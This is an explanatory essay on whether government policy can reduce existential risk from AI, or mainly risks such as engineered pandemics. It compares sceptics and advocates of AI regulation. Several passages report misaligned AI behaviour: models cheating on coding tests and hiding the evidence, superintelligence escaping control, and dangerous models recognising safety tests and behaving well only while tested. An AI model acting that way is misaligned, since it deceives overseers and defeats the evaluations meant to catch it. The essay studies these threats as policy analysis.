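# Can policy action reduce the risk from AI, or only other existential risks?

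## The question and the terms it uses

An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out early or permanently loses most of its prospects. Lists of such risks usually include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impact and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). "Policy action" covers what governments and international bodies do about these risks, which includes spending money, making rules, negotiating with rivals and deciding which risks deserve attention. People who agree that AI could end or cripple civilisation disagree about what policy action can do about it. Some think it works against the other risks but hardly at all against AI. Others think that governments can reduce the risk from AI, that only governments can, or that governments will make it worse.

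### Existential risk and AI risk

*Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014), a chapter for the British government's chief scientific adviser, counts two outcomes as existential catastrophes. Either humanity goes extinct, or it survives but drastically and permanently loses its chance of a desirable future. By this definition, a war that killed a hundred million people but left the rest able to rebuild would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one.

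Some of these risks come from nature and some from human action, and Beckstead and Ord argue that the natural ones are small. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction were 1 in 500 per century, their chance of lasting this long would be 0.998 to the power of 2,000, or just under 2 per cent. So the true natural risk is probably lower. *Homo erectus* lasted some 18,000 centuries, and the same calculation with a risk of 1 in 5,000 per century gives about 2.7 per cent (the chapter gives "less than 2%", an error that doesn't affect the argument). Human-made risks have no comparable record, and the little evidence there is isn't reassuring. President Kennedy later put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at somewhere between one in three and even.

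Engineered pathogens are the non-AI existential risk that will come up most often. Natural selection limits how deadly diseases become, because a germ that spreads easily and kills nearly everyone runs out of hosts. Engineering could remove that limit. In 2001 Australian researchers modified mousepox, a disease that mice normally survive, and accidentally produced a strain with a fatality rate of 60 per cent, even in mice immune to the original.

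AI risk here means existential risk that arises from building and using advanced AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts it by who or what is responsible. One category is misuse, in which people use an AI system to do harm, and the system may work exactly as its designers intended. For example, a terrorist group might use a model to help it make a pandemic virus. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

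Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Misalignment is a failure in the system itself, which pursues something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, gives a small example from current models, which may cheat on a coding test and then clean up the evidence. The existential version involves superintelligence, which Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe as general AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive capacities. A superintelligent system that cheated on its task and hid the fact might leave nobody able to correct it. Bengio and colleagues call the result loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts cases in which people passively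 cede control.

Other classifications have more categories. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, adds mistakes, which ordinary testing can mostly catch, and structural risks, which tend to need separate remedies. Its strategy focuses on misuse and misalignment, as does most of the policy debate.

The risk from AI overlaps with other existential risks in one case, a plague that terrorists design with the help of AI. A rule requiring DNA suppliers to check their orders would reduce that risk without regulating AI. Anyone who thinks governments can do something about engineered pandemics therefore accepts that they can do something about one part of AI risk. The disagreement is mostly about misalignment. Governments also can't treat misalignment and misuse as one problem, since progress on one may worsen the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025)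 argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that reliably does what its user wants will also do so for a malicious user.

### What governments can do

Policy action comes in four kinds, and the table gives an example of each for AI and for pandemics. All the pandemic examples and the AI funding example are proposals from *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group then at Oxford University. The AI treaty is a draft from Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The Californian law has been enacted, and the summit has taken place.

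| Kind of action | Example for AI | Example for pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Subsidies for safe virtual environments in which to develop and test AI | Money for broad-spectrum vaccines, antivirals and antibiotics |
| Rules | California's SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety frameworks | A duty on DNA-synthesis companies to screen orders and verify customers |
| Coordination | A treaty to gather specialised AI chips in a limited number of data centres under international supervision | Safe biotechnology for developing countries in return for safety and monitoring systems |
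| Agenda-setting | The 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where world leaders asked for a shared evidence base on AI | An entry for engineered pathogens in national risk registers |

Funding is the easiest of these to describe, though somebody still has to choose the projects. Rules are more complicated, because a law has to define which systems it covers and include a way to find out whether a model is dangerous. Most proposals aim at frontier models, the most capable of their time, and some identify them with a compute threshold, a number of training operations above which a model is covered. The usual way to check for danger is an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or is inclined to do. In their safety frameworks, developers state which dangers they test for and what they do when they find them. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in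 2025. Before they trust a regulator with any of this, sceptics of AI policy want a firmer test, a legible standard of safe and unsafe that experts accept and an official can apply.

Coordination matters because a unilateral pause, in which one country or company stops while its rivals continue, may change little except who builds the dangerous system. A joint pause avoids that problem but requires verification, the means by which each party checks that the others comply.

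Other kinds of policy action depend on agenda-setting, even though it sounds like the weakest kind, because a ministry won't regulate or fund work on a problem it has never heard of. Some people expect governments to take AI risk seriously only after a warning shot, an alarming event short of catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues describe the risk of waiting as part of an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

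### Why the largest risk may not deserve the most policy effort

A person can consistently believe that AI is the largest existential risk and still devote all their policy work to pandemics. The better use of the same effort is the one that removes more risk, which depends on both the size of the risk and the share of it that policy can cut.

Suppose, using invented figures, that AI carries a 10 per cent chance of existential catastrophe this century and engineered pandemics carry a 2 per cent chance. Suppose also that a given amount of policy effort could cut either the AI risk by a hundredth or the pandemic risk by a fifth.

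- AI: 10% × 1/100 = 0.1 percentage points removed
- Pandemics: 2% × 1/5 = 0.4 percentage points removed

The smaller risk wins by four to one. For AI policy to draw level, it would have to cut the AI risk by a twenty-fifth. (Strictly, a world that escapes the plague may still fall to AI, so if the two risks are independent the pandemic work adds about 0.36 points to the chance of avoiding both, and the AI work just under 0.1. The order stays the same.)

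Two people can agree that the risk from AI is 10 per cent and still reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about how much of that risk policy could remove. Somebody who thinks policy could cut it by a tenth, or one percentage point, should switch from pandemic work to AI policy.

Two positions in this debate do not fit the assumption that policy removes a small fraction of the AI risk. Yudkowsky thinks that partial measures achieve almost nothing. He argues that if governments shut down 5 per cent of AI research, everyone would still die, only slightly later. On his account the fraction stays near zero until a ban covers the whole world, and then it jumps. The fraction may also be negative. If clumsy rules raised the AI risk by a twentieth, from 10 to 10.5 per cent, the harm would outweigh the entire benefit of the pandemic programme.

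Nobody has measured these fractions, and estimates of the risks themselves are hardly more certain. Beckstead and Ord report a 2012 survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, of whom 29 replied. The median respondent gave an 8 per cent chance that the consequences of machines able to do most human jobs would be "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Beckstead and Ord warn against taking that figure at face value, because the response rate was low and skill at building AI systems differs from skill at forecasting their effects on society.

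### How the question arose

In 2014 the comparison between AI and other existential risks hardly came up. The Future of Humanity Institute brief from that year covered four technologies: synthetic biology, geoengineering, distributed manufacturing (3D printing and its possible successors) and artificial general intelligence. Its authors reasoned that governments should address these dangers as one class because the sensible responses to them are often similar. Their reasons for expecting markets to neglect these dangers apply to AI as much as to viruses. Even so, the brief's list of longer-term measures for national governments leans heavily towards biology. Only one of the nine measures, a subsidy for test environments, mentions AI.

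The brief also valued all future economic activity at more than $2,000 trillion, spread a 10 per cent chance of technological catastrophe evenly over a century, and assumed that such a catastrophe would destroy a tenth of the value of civilisation. These figures imply a cost of at least $200 billion a year for the risk as a whole. They don't show how much of the risk any measure would remove, or whether that share would be the same for a virus and for an AI system.

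Bostrom and colleagues then treated superintelligence as a policy problem in its own right, paying special attention to developers who neglect safety as they race to be first. By then, people worried about AI were also debating whether policy was worth their effort. In *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy*, Richard Ngo defended policy work against the more pessimistic Ben Pace, citing how much influence governments have and how uncertain the nature of AI risk is. Pace wrote in October 2019 that the AI safety community had no actionable policy advice for a US president.

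Two months later, a reader on a web forum about AI risk raised the doubt while asking for introductory reading on AI policy. The reader could think of very few government actions that would help with the core problems. Someone replied with surprise and listed several. The reader answered that governments do sane and useful things only where a clear, legible standard exists, and that AI safety had none. That exchange frames much of what follows. *How major governments can help with the most important century* presents a more moderate version of the doubt. It says governments could play crucial roles later, but expresses nervousness about most ways they might get involved at the time.

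By 2026 some of the doubters had come to support legislation. Yudkowsky says he drew the libertarian lesson as a child that government is violence, but he now argues for a worldwide law against further escalation of AI capabilities. He says he told the people behind a proposed national ban on new data centres that a superintelligence could kill just as easily from another country. They later added limits on chip exports, and he found politicians "a lot more sensible" than his early reading had led him to expect. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, changed his position less. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Ball opposed SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill, and now supports its successor, SB 53. Two cases don't show a trend, and the two men now hold very different positions, but both once had strong reasons to distrust this kind of legislation.

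Official attention had grown as well. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists catastrophic and existential risks among its five classes of AI risk, but describes the conditions that could trigger them as still poorly understood. One of the report's three leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was also an author of the 2014 brief. The report assessed 24 countries and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical safety and evaluation, which is roughly the gap the 2019 questioner complained about.

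Four views are now in play, and they differ mainly over the fraction in the sum above.

- Policy action helps mainly with other existential risks, because governments cannot yet tell safe AI from unsafe AI.
- Ordinary policy can reduce AI risk too, and Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, would have governments avoid overregulation now while they build the capacity to regulate competently later.
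- Only a binding global law can help, a position so strict that, as The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* describes it, Yudkowsky regards even model evaluations as meaningless.
- AI policy is likely to make matters worse, since premature rules, in Ball's warning, could cause the very outcomes that their drafters want to avoid.

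## The case that policy helps mainly with other risks

Sceptics of AI policy rely on two claims. The first is that a single careless AI project could cause a catastrophe, so rules that bind most developers are not enough. The second is that governments act usefully only when somebody can give them a clear test of what is safe. Someone who accepts both claims can still support arms treaties or rules for DNA suppliers, because officials can count warheads and check orders against a list of known pathogens.

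### How many people have to cooperate

*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky's chapter in an academic volume on global catastrophes, sorts plans for reducing a risk by how many people have to take part.

- A unanimous strategy needs everybody, because one defector or a small group can ruin it.
- A majoritarian strategy needs most members of some large body, such as a parliament, a national electorate or the United Nations.
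- A local strategy needs enough will, talent and money in one place to get a particular job done.

Yudkowsky considered unanimous strategies unworkable, although people keep proposing them. Majoritarian strategies sometimes succeed if their supporters have decades and some luck, but he warned that history books mostly cover the movements that had an impact. He usually preferred local strategies, because raising a hundred million dollars, though not easy, is far easier than changing global politics.

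Most policy action is majoritarian, meaning that it works if most people comply. A speed limit saves lives even though some drivers ignore it. AI law could work the same way under two assumptions that Yudkowsky's chapter names: the first powerful AI cannot do catastrophic damage on its own, and aligned AIs ("Friendly" in the chapter) can protect people from a misaligned minority if they are the majority. A legislature could then make researchers publish their safety strategies, or penalise those whose systems did damage, and a few offenders wouldn't matter much. California's SB 53 now imposes a similar publication requirement.

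Yudkowsky thought the assumption about the first AI was probably false. He believed a system able to improve itself might become overwhelmingly powerful within weeks, and that the first system to do so would settle the outcome for everyone. If ninety-nine developers obey a law and the hundredth builds a misaligned superintelligence, the law has failed. One team has to build an aligned system before anyone else builds a worse one, which is a local strategy, though a technically very difficult one. Yudkowsky treated whether a lone defector can destroy the world as a fact about AI that no legislature can change.

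He also doubted that governments could control the hardware. To stop the spread of nuclear weapons, they can concentrate on plutonium and enriched uranium, but the raw material of AI, computer chips, was already in people's phones and dishwashers. He could imagine effective rules for the few most expensive computers, but he wouldn't rely on them to prevent AI, because laptops eventually become as powerful as earlier supercomputers. This argument is weaker now that developers train frontier models in data centres full of specialised chips, and the treaty that his own institute has drafted is aimed at those chips.

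The classification also leaves out the use of force. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky treats halting a dangerous technology as something that requires a unanimous strategy, which he considers impossible. But a law against murder doesn't need the consent of murderers, and a ban on a technology doesn't need the consent of every country if a powerful majority can detect and stop violations by the rest. Yudkowsky now calls for a worldwide law, which would count as a unanimous strategy in his 2008 terms and is possible only if someone can enforce it.

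The chapter also describes an easy case, in which a single aligned AI could help human institutions block any number of misaligned ones. This case would hold if the institutions could reliably tell aligned AIs from misaligned ones. Whether they can was the central question in the forum exchange of December 2019.

### Governments and legible standards

The person who answered the 2019 question suggested that governments fund safety research, build aligned AI themselves, pass laws against races to the bottom between companies, and monitor AI systems. The questioner rejected all four suggestions because there was no legible standard for governments to follow. The questioner called governments "much stupider than people" and thought they would not act sanely without such a standard.

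This premise rested on thin evidence, the questioner's impression that officials can't tell which electric car batteries are promising, or even physically plausible. The reply did make an exception for DARPA and IARPA, research agencies that serve the American military and intelligence services, which start many projects and cancel most of them. The questioner was willing to bet that DARPA could make progress on alignment, but only if somebody first gave it clear targets.

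From this premise the questioner concluded that ordinary policy would have a major impact only if three things were true together.

1. Advanced AI arrives across many developers, and no single project leaves the rest behind.
2. Researchers have solved alignment, and everyone concerned knows that the solution works.
3. Aligned systems cost more than systems that cut corners, and the corner-cutting systems still do what their operators want in the short term.

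In that world, misalignment resembles pollution. Every developer is tempted to skip the expensive method, and each misaligned system adds to a shared danger. Governments know to tax or outlaw pollution, but a tax or ban on misaligned AI would have to be global, because a country that stayed outside would profit from its cheaper AI. The questioner thought this would be about as hard as climate policy.

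Suppose one project pulls far ahead, say because DeepMind builds a system that automates AI research. Its staff would know more about the situation than any official could, so the questioner thought the law could add little. A team that cares about alignment will do its best anyway, and might lose time working around the legislature. If a team uses good alignment methods only because the law requires them, something has already gone badly wrong. The questioner expected something closer to the Manhattan Project, with the technical leaders working alongside the military, and doubted that anyone except the engineers and the most senior officials could influence it.

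Officials can't permit only aligned systems if nobody has solved alignment, or if experts can't agree that a proposed solution works. Their remaining options are to ban AI, machine learning, or every system above some compute threshold. The questioner called such a ban "a non-starter". And if aligned systems are as cheap and capable as the others, developers will choose them without a law.

The questioner allowed for one other way governments could help, an "extreme scenario" in which a global coalition builds safe AI, outlaws all other attempts to build advanced AI, and monitors the world's computing hardware while its researchers work out how to proceed. The questioner called this "maybe good, if totally implausible".

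The same premise also defeats milder proposals. One was a rule that any AI above a certain amount of compute must pass a comprehensive review of the chance that it would work against humanity before it goes into use. The rule's effectiveness depends almost entirely on the review. A government does well to require one if people know how to carry it out, but otherwise the rule is "security theater". A board that investigates every powerful system once a year has the same problem. (How well anyone can test AI systems is partly an empirical question, and the evidence has grown a great deal since 2019.) Public research grants fail for a similar reason, because officials would have to tell real safety research from work that only carries the label. To the proposal that governments build aligned AI themselves, the questioner replied that they could do so only after somebody had already solved the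 problem.

The questioner was less certain than this summary may suggest, claiming to believe the arguments at something like 60 to 75 per cent, and listed what would change the conclusion:

- clear and legible standards for aligning AI are on their way;
- either the pollution scenario or the global coalition is what will actually happen;
- verified alignment methods will exist, but companies won't use them by default, perhaps because they are more reckless or short-sighted than they seem;
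- governments are far more competent than the questioner believed, or will become so in time;
- people worried about AI are entering policy in order to keep the government's reaction small and sane, and are coordinating well;
- a single project takes the lead, and its team doesn't care about alignment or about humanity as a whole.

These are large concessions, and a rough sum shows how much they matter. Take again the invented figures of one percentage point of risk removed by AI policy, if the questioner is wrong, and 0.4 points by the same effort on pandemics. Somebody who is 60 per cent sure that AI policy is useless should still expect it to remove 0.4 points on average, as much as the pandemic work. At 75 per cent the figure is 0.25. Now suppose that, if the questioner is right, AI policy also does harm and adds half a point of risk. Its expected benefit falls to 0.1 points at 60 per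 cent confidence, and at 75 per cent it becomes an expected loss of about an eighth of a point. (Partial belief in a string of arguments isn't quite a probability, so the sum is only a guide.)

On these figures, doubting that policy works is not enough to justify avoiding it. The questioner also has to argue that governments do damage, and did argue this. The questioner's reply predicted that a legislature frightened by AI would settle on some compromise and put "semi-random obstacles" in the way of the experts trying to solve the problem.

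### COVID-19 as a practice run

The 2019 argument rested on a general impression of governments. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's who posts as So8res, proposed a test. In early 2021 he had urged effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, to do all they could to make governments sane about biological risk, which he saw as a rehearsal for AI.

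His example was gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. A pandemic had just killed people in the tens of millions and cost trillions of dollars. The laboratories often ran on public money, so governments could simply stop paying. Hardly anyone had a commercial interest in the work, which Soares attributed to "half-a-dozen researchers thinking it's cool". In AI the money behind rapid development is enormous, and the argument for expecting catastrophe is more abstract. If governments could not manage the easy case after a real pandemic, he reasoned, they would not manage the hard one after a warning shot. By October 2022 he judged that the effort had achieved "approximately nothing". (An American order pausing federal money for some of this research came only in May 2025.)

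Soares's argument is awkward to use as a case for working on pandemics instead of AI, because his example of failure was pandemic policy. Anyone who cites him and then recommends pandemic policy has to explain why governments that learned so little from COVID-19 will do better next time. One answer is that a problem can be much easier than AI and still take more than two years of lobbying, but that answer also weakens the test.

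Several people made that reply. One person with experience of institutional reform noted that campaigners outside effective altruism expect to spend six to ten years on a significant law and to fail repeatedly before it passes. A recent American law on drug prices owed much to a campaign that took eight years and cost $100 million. Another person said that $30 billion for pandemic preparedness had dropped out of President Biden's main spending bill, and concluded that its supporters had enough connections to get the money onto the agenda but not enough power to keep it there. A reader who had followed events from Britain remembered the period differently, and had come away thinking that influencing policy was easy, effective and neglected.

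Others questioned how much a single failure shows. Replying to Soares, Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that a government may be competent at one thing and incompetent at another that is objectively easier. He saw perhaps a 10 per cent hope of sane behaviour on AI, and asked for cases in which governments had dealt well with something harder than COVID-19. Readers proposed the repair of the Y2K computer bug, the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, the search for dangerous asteroids and the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. The person who listed these thought that a government's response depends on details such as whether the danger threatens the decision-makers, whether the harm comes suddenly and whether a remedy is available.

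Nuclear non-proliferation is probably the best of the examples, because many states had strong reasons to want the bomb. The commenter LawrenceC pointed out that both superpowers wanted to stop its spread and could put pressure on smaller countries. As Kaj Sotala remembered it, earlier research by Anders Sandberg found that governments can easily ban things "as long as nobody really wants to have them", such as chemical weapons, human cloning and the gases that damage the ozone layer. AI doesn't meet that condition, because people plainly want it.

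A defender of Soares accepted that governments had succeeded in the listed cases but denied that this was a reason to rely on them for AI, which the defender considered harder than anything governments have ever achieved. Relying on them would make sense only if advisers had shown that they could get a government to perform better than any in history, and after COVID-19 they had not even got one to match its own record on Y2K. The defender also quoted Yudkowsky's argument that AI is a harder problem than nuclear weapons because more powerful AI systems bring more wealth and the point at which they become dangerous is unpredictable. The nuclear case would be closer to AI if bombs had produced growing quantities of gold and then, at some unpredictable point, set fire to the atmosphere.

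This rejoinder is consistent, but its conclusion depends on a prior judgement of how hard AI is and how much of the work governments have to do. If AI is harder than everything governments have done before, even success in pandemic policy would have proved little. Soares anticipated two reasons for hope. The first was that the interventions AI requires may be small and needn't be precise, a view he admitted he didn't really understand. The second was that advisers on existential risk may have been too junior in 2021 and may have more influence later. He had some sympathy for that, but asked why anyone should expect the voices of reason to be so much louder in 2041.

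Two forecasts posted under the article show how much people who took AI risk equally seriously disagreed. A commenter called elifland gave a 75 per cent chance of at least one warning shot, then 50 per cent that people working on alignment would have a good plan ready, 35 per cent that they would have the influence to carry it out, and 5 per cent that the plan would turn a doomed world into a flourishing one. Multiplied together, these give a 0.66 per cent chance of success. Thomas Larsen thought a warning shot unlikely, at under 10 per cent, but gave an 80 per cent chance that one would shift effort from capabilities to alignment, and 70 per cent that the shift would be enough. Given a warning shot, then, Larsen's chance of success is 56 per cent and elifland's is just under 0.9 per cent. Larsen was counting mainly on AI companies, and Rohin Shah likewise thought a warning would matter chiefly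 because they would take alignment more seriously. If that is right, Soares could be wrong about warning shots even if he is correct about governments.

An AI warning shot may be harder to recognize than COVID-19 was. A comment under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the essayist Gwern, who argued after Microsoft's Bing chatbot misbehaved in 2023 that "warning shot" is a conclusion rather than an observation. Since nothing terrible has happened yet, someone else can always call the same event a minor bug. *Preparing for a warning shot* defends the hopeful view on the ground that most governments are reactive by design, and so are far better suited to responding to a failure everyone has seen than to preventing one that may never happen.

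### Whether policy is worth a career

The sceptics' advice is about where a small number of people should put their effort, a question Ngo and Pace debated publicly in Berkeley in 2018. Pace's case against policy careers started from the idea that impact is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme results dominate the average, as they do for wealth but not for height. He thought that small groups have been able to achieve far more since the industrial revolution than before it, so talented people should look for long shots. He considered AI policy a poor place to find them or to learn to think that way. He said he had spent only 20 to 30 hours thinking about policy careers.

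Ngo replied that spectacular success often changes little. If Facebook had not become the dominant social network, MySpace would have. When he looked for very large improvements over the previous half-century, he found the eradication of smallpox, space technology and the internet, all of which governments drove. A reader added that small groups of passionate people have also made the world much worse, and Ngo agreed, giving revolutions as an example.

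Ngo also had a particular route in mind, in which AI systems short of human level would one day cause an economic or political shock, governments would panic, and officials would turn to whoever had worked out what to do. He took the idea from Milton Friedman, and cited the influence of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British think tank, on Margaret Thatcher. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* similarly argues that crises create an opportunity for new policy, and that people often adopt whatever is ready and looks easy. On this account, policy work does the most good in the quiet years before a crisis, and a lack of results in those years is weak evidence of failure.

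Influence is not especially expensive either. Published figures put American lobbying at about 12,000 active federal lobbyists and $3.5 billion a year, from which another reader estimated that 1 per cent of the total would take 120 people and $35 million annually. The same reader thought it would be a mistake to spend the money before anyone knew which policies would help, which is also the sceptics' objection.

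Underneath all this the two men disagreed about something that has little to do with government. Ngo thought that researchers would probably find a technical solution to alignment, but that most solutions would need careful oversight, and he gave that oversight about even odds. Pace thought a solution improbable, but expected people to implement it well if it came. The chance of a good outcome is the chance of finding a solution multiplied by the chance of using it properly. Apart from Ngo's even odds, the starting figures here are invented:

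| | Chance of finding a solution | Chance of using it well | Good outcome | Gain from 10 points more on finding | Gain from 10 points more on using |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo | 70% | 50% | 35% | 5 points | 7 points |
| Pace | 10% | 90% | 9% | 9 points | 1 point |

Two people with these beliefs could agree completely about how competent governments are and still give opposite career advice.

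### If alignment is not a single problem

That multiplication assumes that researchers either solve alignment or fail to, as does much of the 2019 argument. The questioner held that governments can help only after researchers have solved the core problems, which assumes that people will be able to tell when that has happened. If progress instead comes in pieces, with one method catching some failures, another limiting the damage from the rest, and no clear point at which alignment is solved, governments have no reason to wait. A regulator can require companies to report accidents or guard their models against theft without certifying any system as safe.

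*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) lists regulation and methods of confining AI systems among the most promising responses for the medium term, and approaches such as building AI that learns human values for the long term. Sotala worked at Yudkowsky's institute, so not everyone there was pessimistic about regulation.

The questioner's dismissal of government-built AI depends on the same assumption, that a working solution would leave nothing for a state to do. But the respondent pointed out that an aligned system might be too expensive to compete, and that a government could afford to run it anyway. Someone would also have to decide who may use it, because a world in which anyone can buy an obedient superintelligence might still go badly.

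The premise about legible standards holds up better, though it proves less than the questioner wanted. It requires only that a standard be clear, and a clear standard can be very crude. The respondent noted that "Never build systems of this type" is legible. So is a compute threshold, and an official can apply either one without understanding alignment. The questioner rejected such bans because they looked politically impossible, but that is a separate prediction that doesn't follow from the premise. The respondent disputed it, arguing that if humanity had good reason to be 90 per cent sure that AI above some threshold would kill everyone, every country would gain from a ban, whereas with climate change each country gains by emitting while the others stop. That seems right, but only for governments that share the 90 per cent estimate, since one that puts the danger at 5 per cent may think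 the race is worth winning.

So the argument is much stronger against moderate regulation, which requires an official to tell a good system from a bad one, than against a blunt prohibition. This helps explain how Yudkowsky could keep most of his old pessimism and end up campaigning for a worldwide ban.

Other steps in the argument hold whatever kind of problem alignment turns out to be. Officials will struggle to choose between research programmes when the experts disagree, and they may struggle more if they have twenty partial methods to compare. Countries that stay outside an agreement will still benefit from doing so. A single defector also remains a problem if one system can suddenly outgrow the rest, because better methods at ninety-nine companies would not protect against the hundredth.

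Soares's argument applies whatever form the solution takes, but it depends on governments having to do something difficult. If the solution consists of several separate measures, governments may already be taking some of them. LawrenceC gave this as a reason for hope, since the American government was already spending heavily on AI research and imposing sanctions on China, and many senators wanted to break up the large technology companies. Another commenter objected that breaking up the companies was the opposite of what AI safety required, because more competitors would mean a fiercer race.

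## The case that governments can reduce AI risk

People who think that governments can reduce AI risk disagree about how much government action that requires. Some expect ordinary measures, such as research grants, reporting rules and export controls, to lower the risk gradually. Yudkowsky now thinks that only a law that applies everywhere can lower it much. Both camps want officials to work on AI now, but their views imply quite different work for campaigners over the next few years.

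### Why markets supply too little safety

In its 2014 brief, the Future of Humanity Institute gave several reasons to expect too little spending on preventing technological catastrophes. One is that protection from a global catastrophe is a public good, which benefits people whether or not they paid for it. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's population, so if it paid the whole cost of preventing a catastrophe, about 96 per cent of the people it saved would live elsewhere. A company would capture even less of the benefit. For some dangers, a single country that refuses to take part could also undo the others' work.

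Lack of experience makes this worse, because providing a public good requires all the parties to agree on what it is worth to prevent something that has never happened. In an ordinary market, by contrast, a few speculators who spot a danger early can move the price for everyone.

The brief also predicted that lobbying would be one-sided. Safety rules impose visible costs on companies and regulators, while the benefits are spread thinly across everybody, and people don't notice the harm that a rule prevents. At least one figure for AI fits that prediction. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites a 2023 finding that industry had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission as civil society did. Finally, many of the people who would benefit are children or not yet born. They can't vote, and politicians who face an election every few years have little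 reason to act for them.

The brief makes a good argument that markets will fail and that somebody has to act on the public's behalf. It gives much weaker grounds for expecting a government to do so successfully, because governments also need one another's agreement, hear mostly from industry and worry about the next election.

To change incentives directly, the brief proposed requiring research institutes in dangerous fields to insure themselves against catastrophic accidents, so that riskier projects would cost more to run. That could work for accidents of moderate size, but it works less well for extinction, since no insurer could pay the claim and no one would be alive to make it. The brief also proposed an anonymous government contact point where scientists and engineers could report safety concerns, an early version of the whistleblower protections that campaigners now want for staff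 at AI companies.

### Why a regulator may not need to solve alignment

The sceptic in the 2019 exchange thought governments could do little until researchers had solved alignment. The respondent thought officials could act with less knowledge than that. For example, they don't have to judge research proposals themselves, because they can ask experts to help allocate the money, as science funders commonly do. The respondent thought this would probably be better than most existing funding for AI safety, which depended on how well researchers could persuade individual donors.

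The respondent also thought that telling safe systems from unsafe ones was "decidedly easier than making an arbitrary agent safe". Similarly, a building inspector can condemn a bridge without being able to design a better one, and a cautious inspector can condemn every bridge that looks doubtful. If five of a hundred AI systems submitted for approval were dangerous, a crude test that failed those five and 40 harmless ones would still keep all five from the public, though the developers of the other 40 would be wrongly refused.

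The respondent admitted that this was mostly an intuition, and it depends on two conditions. First, the dangerous systems have to fail the test, but they may pass if they can recognise it and behave well while it lasts. How often that happens is an empirical question for later. Second, the government has to be willing to reject 40 harmless and perhaps very profitable products. It would face pressure to relax the test early on because the industry is so rich.

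The respondent argued that people knew too little about the problem to dismiss the resources of the world's most powerful institutions. This is a sound reason to study AI policy, but it doesn't favour any particular law, and the respondent did not have a plan for governments to start on in 2019.

### What light rules might do

By 2026, one supporter of a worldwide ban on superintelligence had examined how specific, milder measures that legislatures were more likely to pass might each reduce the risk of extinction. The table lists the main ways these measures could help and their limits.

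| Measure | How it might reduce the risk | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on AI chips | Slower progress abroad eases the race and leaves more time for safety work | Other countries may build their own chip industries |
| A public body for safety standards | Companies can adopt good practice more easily, and later laws have an overseer ready | Its standards bind nobody until a law requires them |
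| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Officials and the public see the danger, and later laws can order a shutdown when a model crosses a line | Tests don't make a model safe, models may recognise them, and companies may train models to pass |
| Publication of safety frameworks | Every developer must have one, and outsiders can press for improvements | Most leading developers already publish one, and a legal duty may encourage them to promise less |
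| Advance notice of large training runs | Governments know who is training what | Unclear, unless the government can also restrict the training |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Staff can expose dangerous behaviour inside companies | The effect on extinction risk is probably small |
| Incident reporting | Officials learn about alarming failures | There may be no incident before it is too late, or nobody may notice it |
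| Security rules against model theft | Rivals and terrorists can't simply steal the best models | Rules that worked would be strict, and skilled thieves might still succeed |

Export controls and security rules directly limit who can build or obtain a dangerous model. Nearly all the other measures in the table produce information, which reduces a danger only if someone acts differently because of it, so the case for them depends heavily on whether governments respond to what they learn. The ban's supporter accepted that light rules can't do much about misalignment on their own, and valued them mainly because they might make stronger rules possible.

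Some of the ban supporter's verdicts on individual policies are debatable. The supporter saw little point in notice of training runs, but had argued earlier that a future ban would need officials who know which companies can develop advanced AI, and such notice would help them find out. The supporter also described export controls as having almost no downside, and dismissed the worry about foreign chip industries because making something harder doesn't make it easier. This argument overlooks that a country that can't buy chips has a stronger reason to learn to make them, and how fast it would learn is an empirical question.

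Light rules have drawbacks too. They slow useful technology as well as dangerous technology, and politicians may decide that one AI law is enough. The evidence on whether small laws lead to larger ones is mixed. Campaigning for light rules also takes time. The ban's supporter thought that campaigners would probably do more good by working for strong rules, but saw no harm in publicly backing a bill that isn't competing with a stronger one. An organisation that spends its year campaigning for a ban can still issue a statement supporting a transparency law.

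Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expected far more from moderate measures. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he defended safety policies that commit a developer to stop if its models become dangerous before its protections are ready. He thought that very good policies of this kind, implemented effectively, might cut the risk tenfold. He reasoned that clear signs of dangerous capabilities will probably appear before a catastrophe, and that developers who have promised to act on those signs must either manage the danger or pause.

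Christiano did not think companies would do this well enough voluntarily, and his estimate of a tenfold cut in risk assumed international coordination to regulate AI. He suggested that, in the meantime, governments could require more protections before anyone trains a larger model, or limit how fast the computing power behind frontier models grows. He also thought that even a tenfold cut might leave a 1 per cent risk of extinction, and that people could reasonably say accepting that risk was not responsible.

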